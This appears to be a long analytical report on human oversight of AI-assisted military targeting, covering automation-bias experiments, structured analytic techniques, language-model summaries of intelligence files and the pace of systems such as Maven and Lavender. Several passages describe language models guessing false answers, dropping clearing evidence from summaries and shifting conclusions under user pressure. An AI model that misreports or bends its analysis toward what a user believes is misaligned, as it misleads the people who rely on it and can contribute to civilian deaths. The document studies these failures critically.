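The officers in the Israeli experiment became warier of the machine when the scenario warned them that civilians might die. When a target is misidentified, that warning is likely to be missing or to understate the harm, because collateral damage estimates take the target's identity as given. Planners who believed that the school at Minab was a naval building, for example, had no reason to count the pupils inside it. The extra caution may therefore not appear in the cases that need it most.

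### What explanations change

*Black Box Warfare* also tested "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation. According to the abstract, these features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. In Shereshevsky's account, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between the human and machine sources.

Whether closing that gap is good depends on which recommendations people then accept. Suppose officers review 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong, and approve 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones:

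| Version of the system | Right nominations approved | Wrong nominations approved | Misidentifications that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 20 |
| Explanation that makes every nomination sound better | 85% | 60% | 30 |
| Explanation that helps officers check | 85% | 20% | 10 |

Both explanations raise overall approval by a similar amount, from about 69% to 84% or 82%. A researcher who measured only willingness to accept the machine's recommendations would credit both with reducing aversion, although one of them adds ten misidentifications and the other removes ten. (All of these numbers are invented.)

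Drawing on Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of research on automation bias and explainable AI, Kahn and colleagues write that the designs that work best against automation bias get users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

The explanation a language model produces most easily is a paragraph of reasons, and a competent model can write one for almost any file. For the Minab target, a model might have written that the building was classified as part of a naval compound, lay beside a known base and had passed several reviews, all of which would have been true. The date of the newest image that anyone had compared with the classification would have been shorter and more useful, because an officer who saw an old date could have ordered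 a new image.

Details such as original reports, dates and the number of independent sources help because the officer can check them against something outside the model. The model's stated confidence does not help unless somebody has measured how often the model is right.

### Difficult cases and reliable tools

Reliance on advice also varies with the person and the task. Horowitz and Kahn scored their 9,000 participants on their familiarity, experience and knowledge of AI. Participants with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with moderate scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

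That is plausible, and if it is right, a short introductory course on AI might make staff rely on it more before longer training made them rely on it less. But switching is not an error in itself, and the 16% could reflect better judgement about when to take advice, or just more confidence in one's own answers. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice, in their smaller sample, AI background made no detectable difference.

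People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and about one point less often for each practice round they had answered correctly. They relied on advice most when they were least able to check it. Relying on advice in hard cases makes sense if the adviser handles them better than the person does. In targeting, the software often won't, because a blurred image or a file with little information limits it as well as the analyst.

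Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their error rates because a feature participants needed was completely hidden, so nobody could have verified the advice. This is a reasonable way to define an error, but it removes the rounds most like intelligence work, where analysts regularly have to judge advice they can't verify.

Horowitz and Kahn cite research by Chong and colleagues (2022) suggesting that people who relied on a poorly performing AI often blamed themselves for the bad results, and so kept relying on it. An analyst whose nominations turn out to be wrong might also blame themselves, but only if they learn of the errors, which may not happen.

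Better tools can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. People presumably stop checking what has never let them down. An invented example shows how much this could cost:

> tool wrong on 10% of files, analysts catch 70% of its errors: 10% × 0.3 = 3.0% stay wrong
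>
> tool wrong on 4% of files, analysts catch 20% of its errors: 4% × 0.8 = 3.2% stay wrong

The second tool makes fewer than half as many errors as the first, but slightly more errors remain after analysts check its output. A tool that was wrong on only 1% of files would leave fewer errors even if nobody checked it. A command therefore can't assume that a more accurate model has reduced misidentification without also measuring how the analysts' checking changed.

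Surveys of officers' attitudes to AI cannot replace that measurement. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such attitudes may well influence what the military buys. But the West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on the overall trust index, despite being more sceptical that AI is more accurate than people, and the index did not predict who followed wrong advice.

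### When the model chooses what the analyst reads

In the aircraft and video experiments, participants could see the evidence as well as the advice. In the aircraft task, they also had to commit to an answer before the adviser gave an opinion. An analyst who starts from a language model's summary has neither protection, because they read the model's wording first and may never see most of the reports behind it.

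*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes a German experiment, the only one here that tested a language model on intelligence questions. In it, 29 soldiers on a master's course in intelligence received 50 news articles. The subject was the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, and only about a third of the articles were directly useful. Fourteen soldiers had an AI tool that answered questions, summarised each paragraph in a sentence and tagged names and places. The other 15 had keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. Both groups had 30 minutes. Seven experienced analysts wrote the reference answers without the AI, taking almost four hours on average.

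Soldiers with the tool scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for those without it. The gain was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the area at the time, and the tool made no significant difference on questions that needed longer, more argumentative answers. Soldiers with the tool also gave probability estimates closer to the experts'. They were no more confident than the others, which is encouraging because a tool that raised confidence faster than accuracy would be dangerous.

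These results support using a model to find facts in a large amount of text under time pressure. They give much less support to using it to identify targets, which depends on judging ambiguous evidence. The experiment was also small, and one of its four authors works for the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

One trick question asked which other nations took part in the US air strike that followed the attack, and another asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The right answers were "none" and "nothing", but the AI search answered both wrongly by guessing, as some models still do when they lack a fact. Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many soldiers copied those answers, which would have directly measured automation bias with a language model.

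The soldiers with the tool outscored the others on every question but one, so they must have done better on at least one of the two trap questions, where the machine's answer was wrong. Some of them evidently checked its answers. But the soldiers without the tool were running out of time and may have left more questions blank, which could also explain the difference.

None of these experiments measured errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. This gap is serious in targeting, because an analyst who never learns about the water in the House 9 trench has no statement about it to dispute.

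Suppose again that a model omits half of the clearing evidence in its files, and that analysts open the original reports in 10% of the cases where the summary looks fine. Then

> clearing evidence that no one sees = 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%

An analyst as resistant to wrong advice as the West Point cadets would do no better here than anyone else. Only raising the 10% would help, and a fluent summary gives people little reason to do that.

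The participants differ from targeting staff too. The American, Australian and German experiments tested students, cadets and members of the public, and the only experienced analysts, seven Germans, worked without the AI. The sessions were also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, and the German experiment allowed half an hour. Someone who uses the same tool every day for months may learn where it fails, or may stop opening the originals, and sessions this short can't show which.

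The aircraft task suggests having analysts record their own judgement before they see the model's. The cadets worked in that order and gave up a right answer only about one time in ten when the machine contradicted it. No one has run the same task with the advice first, so it isn't known how much of their resistance came from the order. An analyst could work this way with the seven entries of the House 9 log, but a folder of 400 reports would take days. With that many, the analyst would have to form a first judgement from a sample, and the choice of sample would matter as much as the summary does.

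## Whether structured analytic techniques catch the error

The troops who followed Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul settled on the wrong man early and kept to that judgement for eight hours, without using a language model. Intelligence agencies usually try to prevent such errors with structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures meant to expose weak assumptions and neglected explanations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false intelligence on Iraqi weapons, a 2004 US law required analysts to use these techniques. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that agencies adopted most of them because they looked sensible, and did little to test whether they worked.

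### Three procedures

In a key assumptions check, analysts list everything that has to be true for their judgement to hold, including what nobody has stated, and then examine each item. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes a CIA paper in which analysts did this for a widely shared judgement and found four underlying assumptions. For each one, they weighed the evidence for and against, noted what they did not know, worked out what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. Reviewers of the Minab target needed to ask that last question, because their case depended on the building still having the function recorded in the database.

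In devil's advocacy, a person or a separate team deliberately argues against the prevailing judgement. They look for gaps or doubtful sources behind the most important assumptions and build the strongest case they can for a different conclusion, which the analysts must then answer. The military calls the team version a red team, and the Air Force inspector general recommended one after the Kabul strike.

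Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy did not reliably make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the view they already held. This is plausible, because a team that knows its critic is playing a part can answer the objections without taking them seriously, and then feel that its judgement has survived a test.

Analysis of competing hypotheses has the longest experimental record of the three. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised it, and the version that British analysts learned has eight steps:

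1. List every possible explanation.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove the rows that don't help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
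6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would confirm or overturn them.

Mandel and colleagues show that step 5 can prefer an explanation that accounts for almost none of the evidence. Suppose one explanation fits four pieces of evidence very well and clashes strongly with a fifth (ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2), while another has ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The technique prefers the second because the evidence against it is weaker. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but few single observations could refute a specific claim such as "this man is a courier".

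For targeting, the rule has one attraction. Evidence that merely fits a suspicion earns no points, however much of it there is.

### The Kabul evidence in a table

The public facts about Ahmadi fit into a small table. The ratings are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones.

| Evidence | Attacker | Aid worker | Does it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence warned of an imminent attack | 0 | 0 | No. The warning would exist whoever was driving this car |
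| US forces linked his car to the warning | 2 | −2 | Yes, if the link was sound |
| He drove around for eight hours, making stops | 1 | 1 | No |
| He loaded containers into the car | 1 | 1 | No |
| A child was in the compound | −1 | 1 | Weakly |
| He worked for an aid organisation | −2 | 2 | Yes, strongly |

The strike team was working from the first four rows. Nobody on the team noticed the child, and the team evidently did not know about the job. Step 4 removes three of those rows, leaving only the link between the car and the warning. The attacker column then scores 0 and the aid worker column −2, so applying the technique correctly would have favoured the wrong answer.

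It would still have shown the team that a day of surveillance had added nothing and the whole case rested on one row. In step 6, the team would then have considered what happens if that row is wrong.

Noticing the child would not have changed the result, since the scores would have been −1 and −2. Also learning about the job would have narrowly reversed it, to −3 and −2. If the analyst had rated the child 0, on the grounds that attackers have families too, the final scores would have tied. This happens because the scale stops at −2, so a shaky link to a warning counts as much against one explanation as a confirmed employer does against the other.

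The table also leaves out base rates. Suppose that ten cars in the city matched the warning equally well, and that the attacker was driving one of them. Any particular aid worker's car was very unlikely to match, so the −2 is a fair rating. But the chance that this driver was the attacker was 10%, and the table still favours "attacker".

A key assumptions check, though much simpler, would probably have served the team better here. It would have required someone to write down "this is the car in the warning", which naturally leads to asking how many other cars it could have been.

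### What happened when analysts used the technique

Mandel and colleagues tested 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to learn the technique in a half-day session and then use it. The other half could work however they liked and learned the technique afterwards.

Analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. Two tribes, the Acanda and Conda, were hostile, and two, the Bango and Dengo, were friendly. Analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5% Acanda, 20% Bango, 30% Conda, 45% Dengo), how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. They could take all of this as accurate. Assuming the traits are independent, Bayes' rule therefore gives correct probabilities of 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

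Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, went through the same analysts' written work to see how they had reached their answers. The two papers together give this picture:

| Measure | Used the technique | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
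| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Final conclusion matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Correlation between an item's rated and real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The technique did not make analysts more accurate. The five-point difference in error could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that the technique made them worse. Both groups did badly. Guessing would have picked the right tribe a quarter of the time, and random numbers would have been off by an average of 33 points.

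The neglect of population shares is the most worrying result for targeting. Leaving them out of the calculation makes the Acanda the most likely tribe, though only one person in twenty belongs to it, and raises the chance that the man is from a hostile tribe from 54% to 69%. The technique's instructions never mention base rates, and analysts who followed the instructions mostly left them out.

The technique's clearest success was that analysts using it were much better at recognising which evidence was useful. But within this group, those who rated the evidence well were hardly more accurate than those who rated it badly, whereas among the other analysts, better ratings went with greater accuracy. A likely reason is that the technique scores evidence on a five-point scale, which discards much of what the analysts have just learned. Of the 25 who used the technique, 20 ended with at least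 two tribes tied.

Few of the analysts followed the technique fully. Five counted only the negative ratings, as step 5 requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Only one applied the rating scale consistently. The experiment therefore measures the technique as newly trained analysts use it. Better training might help, though Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier report of army intelligence officers who resisted the technique even after training and repeated instruction.

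The control group also used some structure, because 16 of its 25 members drew a table without being asked to.

Dhami and colleagues expect the technique to do even worse on real problems, where the evidence is ambiguous and sometimes deceptive. That is plausible for the rating and scoring. It is less convincing for step 1, listing the hypotheses, because the task supplied all four tribes. The technique's main promise in a case like Kabul is that it makes a team committed to "attacker" write down a second hypothesis, and the experiment couldn't test this.

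A table can also mislead by splitting one possibility into several, as the totals above 100% show. When analysts judged only whether the man was hostile or friendly, their two probabilities added up to about 100%, but when they judged each tribe separately, the total was far higher. A target file that lists "fighter", "courier" and "financier" separately, beside a single "civilian" category, may similarly inflate the probability that the person is hostile.

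### Uncertain sources and repeated evidence

In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel used evidence more like an intelligence file. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented cases about a graffiti suspect who was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case contained a background check that called one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants. The claims carried NATO's standard ratings, from A to F for the source's reliability and from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility.

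Participants first stated the probability they attached to each word and rating, so the researchers could compare people's later judgements with their own standards. Those who used the technique did no better on any measure. They were slightly less consistent when they saw the same case with the two explanations swapped, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

People who used the technique also gave weight to evidence that they should have ignored. A report with even odds of being right gives the analyst no information, but such reports moved the ratings about a third as far as reports that were certain to be right. Intelligence files contain many claims from sources of unknown reliability that are marked "possibly true". Giving each of these claims its own row in a table encourages the analyst to rate it.

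Duplicated evidence causes similar trouble. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment they ran with Irwin in which users of the technique rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. This tendency was stronger when the duplication was more obvious, perhaps because the technique has users work through one row at a time and includes no step for considering how the rows relate.

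Reducing confirmation bias was a main reason for inventing the technique, but the evidence that it does so is mixed at best. Karvetski and Mandel cite Martha Whitesmith's 2019 finding that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. Artner and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment that found a reduction only among people with no professional intelligence background. They also describe two experiments published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved the accuracy of analysts at regional military intelligence centres in one but had little effect in the other.

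Most of these studies are small and some tested members of the public, so it matters whether intelligence analysis is a special case. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis of how the order of evidence affects judgement, found no compelling reason to think it is. It also found that the order effect probably depends on the volume of information and on how much people rely on memory, both of which differ greatly between a laboratory and a campaign.

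Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a more general criticism in 2018. As the University of Texas at Austin summarises their argument, they ask how anyone could know that the techniques help without reliable measures of overcorrection. The concern is realistic, because Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work in which analysts' strategic forecasts were already underconfident. A procedure that taught those analysts to doubt themselves more would have made their forecasts worse. Chang's group also coined the term "noise neglect" for agencies' failure to consider that a procedure with many vague steps might make judgements less consistent. The mirror-image graffiti cases gave some support to that possibility.

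Overcorrection is a less serious fault in targeting than in forecasting. Excess doubt lets real fighters go, which is a drawback, but the law already requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Producing too many ties between competing explanations would therefore be a weak objection to a check on target files.

### Arithmetic instead of procedure

Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the analysts' answers afterwards, which worked much better than the technique. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would each drop by five points. This adjustment alone cut the average error by 35%, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it by 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

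Averaging the analysts' judgments reduced error partly because averages avoid extreme answers. Averaging random numbers cut their error by a comparable amount. But averaging the analysts' judgments also made the ranking of the tribes more accurate, which averaging random numbers did not do, so the analysts as a group had information that their individual judgments expressed badly.

Asking two or three analysts to separately estimate a probability for each target file would take little effort. It would remove some of the noise in individual judgements but none of the error that all the analysts share. Three analysts reading the same outdated record of the Minab school, for example, would have agreed.

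Training in probability may help too. Karvetski and Mandel report an earlier study in which only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the explanation they had just judged more probable. After brief training with diagrams that break a population into counts, 83% did. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that agencies should combine forecasting methods with structured techniques. That is more promising than adding steps to the tables. But forecasters learn from seeing how their predictions turn out, and analysts who identify targets seldom get that feedback.

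### The case for a record that others can inspect

Defenders of the techniques cite benefits other than accuracy. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer's account of his own method, recommends it for controversial issues partly because it leaves an "audit trail" of what the analysts considered. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, accepts that gains in accuracy may be modest, but values the techniques for making reasoning more transparent and easier to defend, and for leaving a record that reviewers can compare with later events.

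Artner and colleagues found some support for structured techniques in a review of 63 US intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. The 18 papers that showed some use of a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgements more clearly than the rest. But this was a small pilot, and the reviewers rated the papers' quality without checking whether they had turned out to be right. The papers that used techniques also dealt mainly with questions about the future, such as a country's political stability. None applied a technique to a factual question about the present, such as the identity of a target.

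It is also unclear how well the technique records an analyst's reasoning. In the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 analysts who used it reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. A reviewer who saw only the table would have misunderstood why they decided as they did. Still, Dhami and colleagues could detect the mismatch because the analysts had written everything down. The record is therefore useful for checking against the decision, but filing it as proof of care would be misleading.

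Even a badly scored table of hypotheses from Kabul would have helped investigators see whether anyone had written down a second explanation, and how much the conclusion depended on the link between the car and the warning.

Gustafson goes further and argues that the discipline of structured work reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement. The experiments above did not test this claim and give no reason to believe it.

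Analysts' most common complaint is that the techniques take too long. Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed mentioned that many analysts find them too slow, especially for work with short deadlines. Advocates reply that structuring the analysis early saves time later in editing and coordination, but a target nomination in a fast campaign may have no later stage in which to recover that time.

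### When a language model fills in the table

If a file holds 400 reports and the analysts are considering four explanations, a table comparing every report with every explanation has 1,600 cells. At half a minute per cell, a person would need more than 13 hours to fill it. A language model could do it in minutes.

Software can already run structured analytic techniques. *Before the Action* (2026) gave 15 models a library of 12 techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses, and let them choose which to apply and in what order across 988 cases. *GroundWork* (2026), a tool for analysts, lawyers and doctors, lets an analyst write two competing judgements and compare both with a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it through worked scenarios and expert feedback, which can indicate whether analysts would want such a tool but can't show whether it makes their judgements more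 accurate.

The first danger is that the model fills the table from damaged material. The invented file on House 9, whose occupant may or may not be storing weapons, shows how much this matters. Here, a likelihood ratio from that example of 3 or 4 against an explanation counts as −1, a ratio of 5 or more as −2, and anything weaker as 0.

| Table filled from | Against "weapons store" | Against "ordinary household" | Favoured explanation |
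|---|---|---|---|
| The original log | −2 (water in the trench) | −1 (one informant) | Ordinary household |
| The first summary | 0 | −4 (two "sources", the building, the possible launch tubes) | Weapons store |

Both tables follow the rules, but the second omits the only row that counted against the suspicion and scores one informant twice. A later structured check can't recover evidence that the summary left out, and its tidy columns may make the result look more thoroughly tested than it did in the summary.

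Adding a column for each row's original source and merging rows that share a source partly fixes double scoring. Shao and colleagues found that the strongest models can allow for dependence between reports when told about it. The human users in the experiment with correlated clues did worse when the duplication was more obvious, so a model may do this step better than people, provided the files record where each statement came from.

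A long table has a less obvious problem, which comes from adding up hundreds of ratings. Suppose that 399 of the 400 reports say nothing about whether a man is a fighter. The model wrongly rates 5% of them as mildly inconsistent with "civilian" and 2% as mildly inconsistent with "fighter", a small lean that it might pick up from a file in which everyone calls the man "the suspect". The remaining report is strong evidence that he is a civilian, and the model rates it correctly. Then

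> score against "civilian" = 399 × 5% × (−1) ≈ −20
>
> score against "fighter" = 399 × 2% × (−1) − 2 ≈ −10

The table strongly favours "fighter" only because small mistakes have accumulated. An analyst with time for only ten rows would not have had this problem. Removing the uninformative rows in step 4 would solve it, but the model has to identify them, and it has just failed to identify 28.

Pressure from the user could produce such a lean. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data analysis, with and without pressure towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right without pressure were often the most likely to change their conclusions under it. A command that buys the most accurate model could therefore get one that is more easily swayed towards what the analyst already believes. Asking for the ratings in a fresh session, without telling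 the model which explanation the team favours, would remove some of that pressure.

The user may also check less. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a similar situation in a 1992 flight-simulator experiment. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so even though their instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. A competing-hypotheses table is also a kind of checklist, and any benefit it has comes from making a person think about each row. Analysts who receive the table already filled in may skip that thinking and still feel reassured.

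Jovchevski and colleagues propose design tools that add friction, so that users have to reflect before accepting a recommendation. A competing-hypotheses table could leave the ratings blank in the few rows of evidence that distinguish between the explanations, and the analyst would fill them in. Analysts would then still do the part of the work in which the British analysts showed a benefit, which was recognising useful evidence.

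The model would be better used on the steps that people skip or do poorly, such as listing the possible explanations and naming observations that could prove the conclusion wrong. In the Kabul case, it could have proposed a column for "aid worker". Of the 25 British analysts who used the technique, seven named no future observations. The other 18 named 68 in total, of which 22 could have supported their conclusion, 19 could have counted against it and 27 could have done either. For any file, a model can write twenty observations that could prove the conclusion wrong, and can search all 400 reports for any that somebody has already made. In the House 9 file, a search for signs that the pipes were for irrigation would have led to the report of water in the trench.

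## What happens when nominations outrun review

Every check described so far takes time. Someone has to open the original report, question an assumption or order a new image, and a staff can do only so much of that in a day. Software that produces targets faster can therefore increase misidentification even if each nomination is as accurate as before.

### The arithmetic of volume

Suppose a command produces 100 nominations a day, of which 5% are wrong, and its reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. New software then raises output to 1,000 a day. The share of wrong nominations stays at 5%, but the same reviewers have a tenth of the time for each file, and their catch rate halves to 40%. By the review formula given earlier,

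> before: 100 × 5% × 20% = 1 wrong nomination a day gets through
>
> after: 1,000 × 5% × 60% = 30 wrong nominations a day get through

Strikes rise about tenfold and misidentifications thirtyfold. If reviewers had caught errors at the same rate as before, ten wrong nominations would have got through. The other twenty get through because reviewers are hurrying.

The halving is an assumption, since nobody has published how catch rates on target files change with the time available. The chance of catching some errors, such as those from an outdated record, hardly depends on time. If the catch rate had fallen from 20% to 10%, misidentifications would have risen only about elevenfold. A surge in nominations would therefore increase misidentifications by the largest factor in the commands that review most carefully.

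The assumption of constant accuracy is probably too optimistic. Analysts who can nominate only 100 targets will tend to pick the ones with the best evidence, so the next 900 will tend to have weaker evidence.

### Options that never reach the commander

When there are too many candidates to review, some process has to determine which ones people see. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, defines the trap as a pattern in which AI-enabled workflows determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any of them.

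Talbert contrasts the triage trap with automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. In the triage trap, the software has already dropped the other targets and explanations, and the commander can only approve or refuse the target on the screen. Training people to be sceptical helps against automation bias, but it can't help them weigh an alternative they never saw. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

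The distinction is useful, though less clear-cut than Talbert makes it. Errors of omission, the neglected half of automation bias, also come from what the machine leaves out. Staffs were filtering information long before AI, when they condensed target folders into briefs. And much of what software filters out has no bearing on misidentification. Civilians are no worse off if it hides nine other barracks, but they can be harmed if it hides the possibility that the tenth is a school.

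Talbert gives an example of a missed enemy from a training exercise, in which an AI system watching hotel cameras lost a role-player who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system gave that camera a lower priority and promoted more confident matches elsewhere. An analyst found the person only by searching the footage manually after another sensor suggested that they had left. This is one anecdote, but nothing had malfunctioned, and without the other sensor nobody would have had a reason to look.

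Some of Talbert's remedies would take little work to implement. The software could hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and the person authorising a strike could state in one sentence why the target qualifies now. Talbert also points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will mostly approve. These measures depend on someone having a minute or two to spend on each target.

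### How fast targeting has become

The most quoted figure on pace comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The 2003 cell is widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

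The corps demonstrated this in exercises, some of which ended with live fire at practice targets. The general in charge judged the project by how efficient targeting became. Efficiency was a reasonable measure for managing a software project, but the results provide very little evidence about misidentification, because practice targets don't include a school that an old database lists as a barracks.

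Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. That would give each of the 20 people 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the head of the agency then running Maven's image recognition said the system could already work at this rate.

The best-documented wartime figures before 2026 are lower. In 2022 the corps used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine. It passed on 70 targets on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

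US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven existed. But Manson, interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, says the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". A thousand strikes also require enough aircraft and missiles, and a list of targets.

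In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the total had reached about 6,000 targets after ten days, which implies an average of roughly 550 a day after the first day. This slowdown is what one would expect if staff had built much of the first day's list before the war, as they had with the entry for the school at Minab. If so, reviewers had far longer than 86 seconds per target. At Minab, the demand for a long list by a fixed date outran review and reportedly led commanders to bypass the alerts about old data.

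Language models presumably add to the pace, although less visibly than image recognition. Manson says they speed up the steps leading to a decision rather than finding targets in imagery. CSIS cites an unnamed official in her book who credits them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, in addition to a tenfold increase from computer vision. Manson also told Hendrix that the system's developers counted six points in a decision where a human was involved. With Maven, software had taken over at three of them, and at one the human had become a supervisor. Each of those points was slow, but a person might have noticed something odd there.

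### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of targets being generated faster than people could review them. Israel used a system called the Gospel, which produced targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars. A second system, Lavender, rated residents by their apparent links to Hamas and at one stage had identified 37,000 potential targets. An Israeli intelligence source said they spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

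At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The speed comes from one source's account of one period, and Airwars' figures don't show how many of the names officers reviewed this way or how many they approved. The Israeli military denied the 2024 reports, saying that its analysts identify targets and that the software only assists them. No official error rate is public. If 5% of the names were wrong, as in the calculation above, 1,850 people would have been on the list by mistake.

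In twenty seconds, a reviewer can check that a file exists and perhaps that the person is an adult man, but can't discover that a phone has changed hands. So in practice the decision was made earlier, by whoever set the score above which a person counted as a target. Lowering that cut-off produces more names and a larger share of wrong ones, because the added cases are weaker.

Kahn and colleagues' explanation of Lavender, that commanders chose how much confidence to require, is compatible with the account of officers approving names in 20 seconds, because an officer may approve names quickly when the command has already decided how many mistakes it will tolerate. In that case, teaching the officer to distrust machines would change very little, and the people to question would be those who set the cut-off.

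Shereshevsky raises a different worry about volume that applies even if every identification is correct. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often refrained, partly because they couldn't find every target. For example, if human analysts identified 100 targets in a year and an AI system identified 50 a day, the software would match that total in two days. One remedy he suggests is that when strikes based on such software endanger civilians, they be allowed only against high-value targets. That would also limit misidentification by reducing the number of nominations. He concedes that nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

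### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia allows a rare before-and-after comparison. Maven's image recognition arrived at a US base there in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix that the Pentagon chose the country partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, analyzes the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is derived from the others.

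| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher rate of deaths per strike. The evidence for that higher rate is weak, because 1 in 7 of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 could easily arise by chance in samples this small.

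Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes there. Strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Allowing strikes on less certainty would by itself produce more strikes and probably more civilian deaths per strike. According to The War Horse, the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, so the rules weren't constant before Maven either.

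Analysts weren't using Maven for part of the comparison's "after" period, which is another reason to doubt that it caused the increase. Kraus writes that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it. They started using it again only after a contractor spent time working with them, and even then more than half of its detections were wrong.

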